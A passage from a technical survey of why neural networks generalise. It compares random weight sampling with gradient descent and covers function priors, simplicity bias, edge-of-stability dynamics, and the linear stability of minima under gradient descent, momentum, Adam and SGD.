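|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
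| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Every lead shrank between 30 and 300 images. But between 300 and 600, GD's lead grew for the deeper model on MNIST, and SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. The accuracies of the trained networks vary by several points, so some of these increases may be noise.

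Pakman and colleagues also found that the peaks narrowed as the amount of data increased, so random networks that fit the data differ less in test accuracy. They conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

How strong the trend looks depends partly on whether the gap is measured as a difference in accuracy or a ratio of test errors. Random sampling and GD both become more accurate with more data, which leaves less room for a difference in accuracy. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as GD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so GD's advantage grew by this ratio. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

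The amount of data may not fully explain the conflicting results, because network width also seems to matter. Yang and colleagues found a smaller high-entropy advantage in wider networks. In the table, SGD's lead is larger for the wider model than for the base model in five of six comparisons. Even with 600 images, the base model has about 127 weights per training image, so part of SGD's lead may come from the size of the networks.

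The experiments also don't show whether the gap would close with more data. The largest training set was 1% of MNIST, and gradient training was still at least 5 points ahead in every case. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights and moderate network sizes differ from normal practice.

### Volume as the probability of a function

Another version of the hypothesis groups weight settings by function, here the labels they give to a fixed set of inputs, such as all the training and test images. The prior probability $P(f)$ of a function $f$ is the chance that a randomly initialised network computes it:

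$$P(f)=\int \mathbf 1[\theta\text{ computes }f]\,p_0(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the initialisation distribution and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the initialisation mass of all the settings that compute $f$. Guess and Check returns a function $f$ that fits the training set with probability $P(f)/P(S)$, where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit.

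These priors are extremely uneven. Zhang and colleagues studied networks with seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible input patterns and therefore $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ possible functions. Among $10^8$ random networks, some functions came up often enough to measure their probabilities by counting. If all functions were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly each compute a different one. The most probable functions give the same output for every input.

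Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) found that, for popular architectures and datasets, $P(f)/P(S)$ roughly matches how often SGD finds each function. They argue that the functions' prior probabilities differ by so many orders of magnitude that the optimiser's own biases make little difference. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this work requires infinitely wide networks.

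Even if the agreement holds for practical networks, SGD could still matter. Suppose functions that generalise well make up 10% of the fitting volume, and SGD favours each of them by a factor of 100. It would then find a good function 92% of the time. On a plot where the priors span 30 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 would look like a modest deviation.

The prior also gives a bound on test error. Few functions can have a high prior: at most a million of them can each have a probability of one in a million or more. A function with error rate above $\epsilon$ classifies $N$ independent examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N\le e^{-\epsilon N}$. Choose a separate threshold $\epsilon_f$ for each function, so that $e^{-\epsilon_f N}=\delta P(f)$. The probability that any function fits the data while exceeding its threshold is then at most $\sum_f\delta P(f)\le\delta$.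 So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that fits the training data has

$$\text{error}(f)\le\frac{\ln\frac1{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{N}$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, a function with prior $10^{-30}$ has an error rate of at most 7.4%. For a prior of $10^{-300}$, the bound is 70%, which is useless for a two-class task.

The bound holds for any method of finding the function, but it explains SGD's success only if SGD finds functions with high prior probability $P(f)$. Zhang and colleagues report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, $\log P(f)$ predicts test error much more reliably than flatness does, including for SGD variants that break the link between flatness and generalisation.

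### When random sampling provably works

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that Guess and Check generalises when a much smaller network could have produced the labels. They call the small network the teacher and the network that fits its labels the student. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess and Check then needs about $1/\tilde p$ attempts or fewer, so in effect it picks from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ candidates drawn before it sees the data. By the same counting argument as above,

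$$N>\frac{-\ln\tilde p+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples are enough for a test error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The remaining step is to show that $\tilde p$ is not too small. Suppose each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, a student matches the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then be anything. With $d_0$ inputs, $d^\star$ hidden units in the teacher and $d$ in the student, this gives

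$$-\ln\tilde p\le(d_0d^\star+d)\ln Q$$

For example, with 100 inputs, 5 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, the bracket equals 1,500, although the student has 101,000 weights. With 16 possible values per weight, about 42,000 examples are enough for a test error below 10% with 95% probability. An argument that counted every possible student would require 2.8 million examples. Simple functions have a large volume here because they leave most of the weights free.

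Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random sampling can also fail completely. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices, $W=W_d\cdots W_1$, must reproduce an unknown low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. Some of their results allow a non-linear activation between the layers. Test error is the error on measurements orthogonal to those in the training set.

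As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product behave increasingly like independent Gaussian variables. Fitting the training measurements then gives no information about the orthogonal ones, so Guess and Check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For two-layer linear networks and suitable measurements, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check generalises worse than gradient descent.

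Depth has the opposite effect. A long product of random matrices is nearly rank one, so if the unknown matrix also has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check fails shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$ as the depth $d$ grows. This theorem requires linear layers and a prior that keeps the size of the product fixed. Experiments on 5×5 matrices with 15 measurements showed both trends, including for leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover.

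The two sets of theorems are compatible, because the bound by Buzaglo and colleagues requires more examples for each hidden unit added to the student, while Alexander and colleagues keep the number of examples fixed as the width grows. The result by Alexander and colleagues may not carry over to images, because it requires test inputs orthogonal to the training inputs. Images of the same digit resemble each other, and even a very wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. That may be why Peleg and Hein saw no harm from width, and why random sampling did slightly better with the wider model in five of the six comparisons by Pakman and colleagues.

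### Simplicity bias

In these examples, the functions with large volumes are simple ones, such as constant outputs, small teachers and matrices of rank one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that this bias is the real reason Guess and Check works. They reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss function, but could not do so with an architecture designed to lack this bias. In their view, the cause lies in how the weights encode functions, so "loss landscape" is a slightly misleading name for it.

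Pakman and colleagues go further and call volume a consequence of simplicity bias. They argue that volume is either circular or ill-defined as a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set. For example, swapping the two labels on every test image while leaving the training set alone doesn't change the volume of any function, but random networks that scored 83% now score 17%. Volume can therefore explain good generalisation only if we also assume that the true rule is simple in the way the architecture favours. A very deep linear network, for instance, would be a poor choice for recovering a matrix of rank three.

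This objection is right about the order of explanation, but it does not make the volume hypothesis redundant. Simplicity bias explains why a random network that fits the training data can do better than chance. The volume hypothesis adds the separate claim that training does no better than such a network, which can be false even when the bias is strong. In the test with 16 images, for instance, random networks that fit the data scored well above chance, but SGD made less than a quarter as many errors.

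## Stability of a minimum under gradient descent

An optimiser can favour one of two solutions even if they occupy equal volumes, because it cannot stay at every minimum it comes near. Under gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$, a minimum is stable if its sharpness is below $2/\eta$ and unstable if it is above.

### Why the limit is 2/η

Near a minimum, as noted earlier, one step turns a small displacement $\delta$ into $(I-\eta H)\delta$. Along the $i$-th eigenvector of the Hessian, the displacement evolves independently of the others:

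$$\delta_i(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,\delta_i(0)$$

The distance from the minimum along the $i$-th Hessian eigenvector shrinks when $|1-\eta\lambda_i|<1$, which means $0<\lambda_i<2/\eta$. If $\lambda_i$ is below $1/\eta$, the run approaches the minimum from one side along that direction. If it is between $1/\eta$ and $2/\eta$, each step overshoots but lands closer than before. Above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands further away, and a single such eigenvalue is enough to move the run away from the minimum.

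*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The table shows how an initial displacement of 1 along the steep direction changes.

| Step size | Limit 2/η | Factor per step | First four steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | −0.80, 0.64, −0.51, 0.41 | 0.00001 |
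| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | −1.20, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 | about 9,100 |

In the shallow direction the factors are 0.91 and 0.89, so the run converges there with either step size.

A zero eigenvalue gives a factor of 1, so a displacement along the surface of minima neither grows nor shrinks. A disturbed run therefore ends at a neighbouring minimum. The original minimum still counts as stable, because the definition only requires the run to stay close to it.

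Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, proved a precise version for regression. They assume that the initial distribution gives every region of positive volume a positive probability, that the network's gradients on the training examples are linearly independent at every interpolating minimum, and that a step never maps a region of positive volume to one of zero volume. If the sharpness at a minimum is below $2/\eta$, gradient descent has a positive probability of converging to a point in any neighbourhood of it. If the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, the minimum has a neighbourhood where the probability of converging is zero. The theorem doesn't cover a sharpness of exactly $2/\eta$, where the linear factor is −1 and higher-order terms decide the outcome. It also doesn't show how large the positive probabilities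 are.

### A product of two weights

A linear network with two weights predicts $abx$. Training it on the single example $x=1$, $y=k$ under half the squared error gives

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-k)^2$$

The minima are the points with $ab=k$, and they all compute the same function, $kx$. As in the two-weight ReLU network of the rescaling example, the Hessian at such a point has eigenvalues $a^2+b^2$ and 0. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2\ge0$, the sharpness $a^2+b^2$ is at least $2|k|$, with equality when $|a|=|b|$.

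With $\eta=0.1$, the sharpness limit is 20. For $k=4$, the minimum $(2,2)$ has sharpness 8 and $(4,1)$ has sharpness 17, so both are stable. The minimum $(5,\,0.8)$ has sharpness 25.64 and is unstable. Rescaling the weights can turn any of these minima into another, so it can make a solution unstable without changing the function it computes.

For $k=12$, even the flattest minima have sharpness 24, so none is stable. A run that starts with equal positive weights close to, but not exactly, $\sqrt{12}$ ends up alternating forever between the slopes 6.4 and 15.6. In general, gradient descent cannot settle on $kx$ when $|k|>1/\eta$. Liang and Montúfar (2025) proved in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* that, when $a$ and $b$ are vectors, the starting points that lead to any minimum have zero total volume above this limit.

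When some minima are stable, a run that leaves an unstable one may find them. With $k=4$ and $\eta=0.1$, start at $(5,\,0.82)$, right beside the unstable minimum. The error $e=ab-k$ goes 0.10, −0.16, 0.24, −0.38, 0.59 and reaches about 4.5 after ten steps. Then it shrinks, and the run settles near $(3.43,\,1.17)$, where the sharpness is 13.1. The oscillation itself caused the drop in sharpness, because each step changes the imbalance between the weights by a factor that depends on the error:

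$$a_{t+1}^2-b_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2e_t^2)\,(a_t^2-b_t^2)$$

Small errors leave the imbalance almost unchanged, but errors of 4 or more reduce it by at least 16% per step at this step size. Among minima with the same $k$, those with less imbalance are less sharp.

Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can raise the sharpness of a solution without limit, but in this example it cannot lower the sharpness below $2|k|$. The lowest sharpness among all the minima that compute a function is a property of the function, and comparing it with the stability threshold $2/\eta$ determines whether gradient descent can settle on that function.

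In this small model the data determine $k$, so when $|k|$ exceeds $1/\eta$ the network cannot fit the data at that step size. A larger network has many interpolating functions, and stability could affect generalisation because a given step size may rule out some of these functions but not others.

### Gradient descent ends close to the limit

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, measured the sharpness of solutions that gradient descent found with different step sizes. They trained a fully connected network on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Both were trained with squared error until the loss was below $10^{-4}$. They averaged each result over five random initialisations.

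| Step size | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

No average sharpness exceeds the limit, as the theory predicts. A more direct test started from a Fashion-MNIST solution with sharpness 19.7, found with a step size of 0.1, and continued training with step sizes of 0.3 and 0.5. These step sizes lower the limit to 6.7 and 4, and gradient descent left the solution in both cases.

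The condition does not explain why nearly all the averages are so close to the limit. Much flatter minima exist, since runs with larger steps reached them. Wu, Ma and E suggested that sharp minima might be far more numerous than flat ones, so that an optimiser that could converge to either would usually end at a sharp one.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found a different explanation by tracking sharpness throughout training. While sharpness is below $2/\eta$, gradient descent on a neural network nearly always increases it, which they call progressive sharpening. This effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls again at the end of training.

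Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With $\eta=0.01$, the sharpness rose to the limit of $2/\eta=200$. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the linear analysis predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then resumed its decline, with frequent short rises, whereas on a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. This regime is called the edge of stability. The same researchers observed it in other networks, including fully connected and convolutional networks and a Transformer trained on text.

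Cutting the step size showed that it had been limiting the sharpness. When they switched from $\eta=2/200$ to $\eta=2/300$ after 6,000 steps of training, the sharpness immediately started rising and stopped at the new limit of $2/\eta=300$.

Progressive sharpening, in which training raises the sharpness until it reaches the limit of $2/\eta$ set by the step size, explains most of the table above. It also suggests why the Fashion-MNIST runs with a step size of 0.01 are an exception. For many networks, gradient descent follows almost the same path at every step size until the sharpness reaches the limit. If the sharpness along that path never gets much above 50, a limit of 200 has no effect.

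At most practical step sizes, sharpness reaches the limit during training, at least for standard networks on CIFAR-10. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG network, a common convolutional design, while approximating infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps that training took with a step size of 0.16.

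The sharpness of a solution found by gradient descent therefore often reflects little more than the step size. This fits Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation for their mixed correlations. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

### Self-stabilisation

What keeps the run from diverging is the next term in the Taylor expansion, as Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed. Suppose the weights are displaced by $x$ from a reference point $\bar\theta$ along the top eigenvector $u$, and write $S$ for the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

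$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar\theta)+xSu+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta)$$

The middle term produces the oscillation. The last term contains the gradient of the sharpness, and gradient descent subtracts this term, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Since $x$ changes sign at each step, the middle terms largely cancel over time, but $x^2$ is always positive, so the reductions in sharpness add up.

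Let $y=S-2/\eta$ be the excess over the limit, $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ the strength of progressive sharpening, and $\beta=\|\nabla S\|^2$. A simplified model of the dynamics is

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right)$$

While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step. Once the sharpness passes the limit, the oscillation grows. When $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again. A change of variables turns these equations into the ones for predator and prey populations.

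Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method, which minimises the loss subject to $S\le2/\eta$. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues along that path and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. In practice, several eigenvalues often reach the limit together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle that case by averaging over the oscillations. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the averaged path follows

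$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\nabla S\right]$$

The added term cancels exactly the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. The derivation is informal, but the resulting equations accurately predicted the long-run paths of a variety of real networks.

The step size therefore caps sharpness. At the cap, the oscillations only offset progressive sharpening, and on average they do not push the run towards minima with sharpness much below $2/\eta$. A penalty on sharpness would instead keep favouring flatter solutions even below the cap.

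### Convergence at the edge

Following a constrained path does not guarantee that the weights eventually stop at a minimum. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proved convergence for losses of the form $l(ab)$, where $l$ has a minimum at $z_*$ and

$$3\,l'''(z_*)^2-l''(z_*)\,l''''(z_*)>0$$

Start with a small enough step size near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above $2/\eta$. The product $ab$ soon begins to alternate between two values on either side of $z_*$, while the weights drift along the curve of minima towards lower sharpness. When the sharpness passes below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the run converges. If the run starts far enough above the limit for this drift to develop, the final sharpness is

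$$\frac2\eta-\frac{3\,l''(z_*)^4}{3\,l'''(z_*)^2-l''(z_*)\,l''''(z_*)}\,\eta$$

up to smaller terms. For $l(z)=(z^2-1)^2$, which describes a four-layer network with weights shared in pairs, this is $2/\eta-8\eta$. A run with $\eta=0.01$ therefore ends at about 199.92, just below the limit of 200.

For the squared error in the two-weight example, the left-hand side of Gan's condition is zero, so the theorem does not apply. That run ended at 13.1, well below its limit of 20. The example illustrates well how a step size excludes functions, but it does not model well how real networks behave at the edge of stability.

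*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) generalises this account, in which gradient descent oscillates across a surface of minima and drifts along it, and includes Gan's condition as a special case. These results do not explain why sharpness rises. Wu, Wang and Fazel's tutorial, *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2025), also lists as an open question which property of a loss function makes large steps workable.

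### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

Other optimisers have other limits. Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above). Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the displacement follows

$$\delta_{t+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_t-\beta\,\delta_{t-1}$$

At the stability limit, the displacement flips sign at every step without changing size. Substituting $\delta_t=(-1)^t$ into the update gives $\eta\lambda=2+2\beta$. The same substitution works for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient after a provisional momentum step. The last column of the table uses $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$.

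| Optimiser | Largest stable sharpness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2/\eta$ | 200 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | $(2+2\beta)/\big(\eta(1+2\beta)\big)$ | 136 |
| Heavy-ball momentum with new gradients scaled by $1-\beta$ | $(2+2\beta)/\big(\eta(1-\beta)\big)$ | 3,800 |

At these settings, a minimum with sharpness 150 is stable under plain gradient descent but not under Nesterov momentum. A minimum with sharpness 300 is stable only under the two heavy-ball versions. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with standard heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum, the sharpness rose to the limit for that method and levelled off there. Training on random batches also changes the limit, even at the same step size.

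Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also give each parameter its own step size, by dividing its update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of these averages. Stability then depends on the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, called the preconditioned sharpness. If $P$ stayed fixed, Adam with its usual momentum setting of 0.9 would become unstable when the preconditioned sharpness exceeded $38/\eta$. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that the preconditioned sharpness settles near this value when Adam trains on the full dataset, even though $P$ keeps changing. They saw the same behaviour in seven related optimisers, each at its own limit.

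However, Adam has a second way to restore stability. If a single parameter's recent gradients have a typical size of 0.01 and $\eta=0.001$, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is 38,000, so the limit on ordinary sharpness is 380. If instability doubles the size of the gradients, the running average eventually doubles too, and the limit on ordinary sharpness rises to 760. Adam can then stay in a region where it was previously unstable. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues observed this cycle in a network whose ordinary sharpness kept rising while its preconditioned sharpness stayed level. The cycle occurred mainly with small step sizes or when the running average adapted quickly. With larger steps, Adam tended to move to flatter regions, as gradient descent does. At comparable training speeds, Adam found sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum.

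Stability under Adam therefore depends on the recent gradients as well as on the minimum. This makes the definition hard to apply at an interpolating minimum, where the gradients vanish and $P$ reduces to a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. With $\eta=0.001$, a stable minimum would then need an ordinary sharpness below about 0.0004, so almost every interpolating minimum would be unstable. Chemnitz and Engel doubt that this calculation is meaningful for real training, because the linear approximation holds only in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the minimum.

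## Stability of a minimum under stochastic gradient descent

SGD computes each step from a small batch, so its behaviour near a minimum depends on the curvature of the loss on individual examples. The Hessian is only the average of these curvatures. Two minima can therefore have the same Hessian and be equally stable under gradient descent, while SGD with the same step size stays at one and leaves the other.

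### Equal average curvature

Wu, Ma and E show this with one parameter $x$ and two training examples, whose losses are

$$\ell_1=\min\{x^2,\;0.1(x-1)^2\},\qquad \ell_2=\min\{x^2,\;1.9(x-1)^2\}$$

Both losses are zero at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so both points are interpolating minima. At 0, each loss has second derivative 2. At 1, the second derivatives are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. (The paper gives the average as 1, but its functions imply 2.) With step size 0.7, gradient descent started near 1 converges to 1. SGD with batch size 1 always left that minimum and settled at 0.

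A step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum at 1 by $1-2\eta$, so this minimum is stable up to $\eta=1$. A step of SGD multiplies it by $1-0.2\eta$ or $1-3.8\eta$, with equal probability. At $\eta=0.7$ these factors are 0.86 and −1.66, so drawing each example once, in either order, multiplies the distance by 1.43. At the other minimum both factors are −0.4, so every step reduces the distance to that minimum.

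SGD's exact limit depends on what stability means for a random process. The average displacement is a poor guide, because it shrinks or grows by the factor $1-2\eta$, exactly as under gradient descent. Runs thrown far to the left and far to the right cancel in the average. Mean-square stability instead requires the average squared distance to stay bounded:

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-0.2\eta)^2+(1-3.8\eta)^2\right]=1-4\eta+7.24\,\eta^2\le1$$

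This gives $\eta\le4/7.24\approx0.552$.

Almost-sure stability requires a single run to return to the minimum with probability 1. Over a long run, SGD draws each example about half the time, so the distance shrinks if one draw of each reduces it:

$$|1-0.2\eta|\;|1-3.8\eta|<1$$

As $\eta$ increases from zero, this first fails when $(1-0.2\eta)(3.8\eta-1)=1$, or $0.76\eta^2-4\eta+2=0$. The smaller root is $\eta\approx0.559$.

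Between the two limits, the distance to the minimum shrinks in a typical run, but the mean squared distance across runs grows. At $\eta=0.556$, the distance in a typical run falls to 0.4% of its starting value in 1,000 steps, while the mean squared distance grows about 1.3 million times. Nearly all of that average comes from a few runs that draw the steep example unusually often.

### Non-uniformity and batch size

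For a network with many parameters, let $H_i$ be the Hessian of the loss on example $i$, so that $H$ is the average of the $H_i$. The spread of the $H_i$ around this average is

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H_i^2-H^2$$

Wu, Ma and E define the non-uniformity $s$ as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. In one dimension, $s$ is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples, which is 1.8 at $x=1$ and zero at $x=0$.

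With batches of $B$ distinct examples, the average squared distance after one step from a displacement $\delta$ is

$$\delta^\top\left[(I-\eta H)^2+q\,\eta^2\,\Sigma\right]\delta,\qquad q=\frac{N-B}{B(N-1)}$$

The first term describes a full gradient step and the second comes from the randomness of the batch. The factor $q$ is 1 for single examples, about $1/B$ for small batches, and zero for the full dataset. If the matrix in brackets has no eigenvalue above 1, the average squared distance can never grow, so the minimum is stable. For this condition to hold, each term must satisfy it separately, which requires

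$$\text{sharpness}\le\frac2\eta,\qquad s\le\frac1{\eta\sqrt q}\approx\frac{\sqrt B}{\eta}$$

A larger step size therefore tightens both limits, while a smaller batch tightens only the limit on non-uniformity. With more than one parameter, however, the bracket condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A displacement that grows in one step may turn towards directions in which it shrinks, so exceeding the limit on $s$ suggests instability but does not prove it.

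The solutions that Wu, Ma and E found with SGD stayed within these limits, often well within them. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01, the non-uniformity was about 350 after gradient descent. After SGD with batches of 4, it was about 100, and the limit for that batch size is 200. With batches of 25, it came close to the corresponding limit.

Smaller batches also lowered the sharpness, which the limits alone do not explain. In all three networks where the two quantities were compared, non-uniformity was roughly proportional to sharpness, so reducing one also reduced the other. This proportionality is empirical and does not follow from the theory.

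### The escape experiment

To test whether non-uniformity drives SGD away from a minimum, Wu, Ma and E reused the Fashion-MNIST solution that gradient descent had moved away from at larger step sizes. They added a second solution, trained on data that included 200 extra images with random labels. Both came from gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and had a sharpness just below the limit of 20. Their non-uniformities were 45.2 and 51.7.

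Training then continued from each solution with SGD at the same step size. Only the batch size changed, so any escape had to come from the sampling of examples.

| Starting solution | Non-uniformity | Batch size | Approximate limit √B/η | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 45.2 | 1 | 10 | left |
| Clean labels | 45.2 | 4 | 20 | left |
| 200 random labels added | 51.7 | 4 | 20 | left |
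| 200 random labels added | 51.7 | 100 | 100 | stayed |

The run with batches of 100 serves as a control, showing that sampling noise alone does not force an escape. The experiment separates cases well below the limit from those well above it, but two starting solutions are too few to locate the limit precisely.

The runs that left the minimum did so within a few steps, far fewer than they needed to converge again. Earlier theories modelled SGD as a particle that random kicks eventually carry over a barrier, with an escape time that grows exponentially with the barrier's height. At a linearly unstable minimum, SGD's distance from the minimum instead grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the escape time grows only logarithmically with the distance to cover.

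All this assumes the loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum, so these experiments used squared error. Cross-entropy has no interpolating minimum at finite weights to analyse.

### Higher moments and the exact limit

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, define a stability condition for each power $k$ of the displacement; mean-square stability is the case $k=2$. Higher powers give more weight to rare, large excursions. In the two-example model, the average fourth power stays bounded up to $\eta\approx0.548$, slightly below the mean-square limit. The averages of all even powers stay bounded only if no single draw can increase the distance, which requires $\eta\le2/3.8\approx0.526$.

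Ma and Ying proved a necessary and sufficient condition for each $k$. They also showed that stability of order $k$ limits the gradients of the network's output. If $g_{ij}$ is the derivative of the output on example $i$ with respect to parameter $j$, then for every parameter

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_{ij}^{2k}\le\frac{2^kB^{k-1}}{\eta^k}$$

With $k=1$, this restricts only the average squared gradient. With larger $k$, a few examples with extreme gradients are enough to violate it.

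For $k=2$, their exact condition requires a search over positive semidefinite matrices, symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, removed the search. They follow the matrix $M_t$ of average products of displacements, $\mathbb E[\delta_t\delta_t^\top]$. If $H_{\mathcal B}$ is the Hessian of a random batch, this matrix evolves as

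$$M_{t+1}=\mathbb E\left[(I-\eta H_{\mathcal B})\,M_t\,(I-\eta H_{\mathcal B})\right]$$

The right-hand side is linear in $M_t$, so stability depends on how much the map can amplify a matrix. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that a positive semidefinite matrix always attains the greatest amplification. The search therefore reduces to an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Define two linear operations on a matrix $M$:

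$$\mathcal C(M)=\tfrac12(HM+MH),\qquad \mathcal D(M)=(1-q)\,HMH+\frac qN\sum_{i=1}^N H_iMH_i$$

The minimum is mean-square stable exactly when the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal C^{\dagger}\mathcal D$, called the generalised sharpness, is at most $2/\eta$. Here $\mathcal C^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\mathcal C$. The generalised sharpness equals ordinary sharpness when each step uses the full dataset. With one parameter and average curvature $a$, it is $a+qs^2/a$.

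To calculate the effect of batch size with the formula, suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, half with curvature 0.2 and half with curvature 3.8.

| Batch size | Generalised sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.62 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.832 |
| 32 | 2.05 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 |

Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that reducing the batch size cannot raise the limit. They also showed that SGD has the same limit as a simpler process, which takes a single-example step with probability $q$ and a full gradient step otherwise. With batches of 32, $q$ is only about 3%, so the simpler process nearly matches gradient descent unless the examples' curvatures differ greatly.

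They tested this on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on part of MNIST. They used large initial weights to start the runs near unstable minima, then gradually increased the step size until the runs left these minima and reached a stable one. With batches of 32 or more, the final sharpness was almost the same as under gradient descent. Generalised sharpness was impractical to compute because the operators act on matrices with $p^2$ entries. For batches of 1 and 2, however, a lower bound on it coincided with $2/\eta$ over a wide range of step sizes, which places those runs at the predicted limit.

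### Limits on the trace and the Frobenius norm

One can obtain simpler conditions by testing particular displacements. Take displacements spread evenly over all $p$ directions, with a batch size of 1. One step multiplies their mean squared length by

$$1-\frac1p\left[2\eta\operatorname{tr}H-\frac{\eta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\operatorname{tr}(H_i^2)\right]$$

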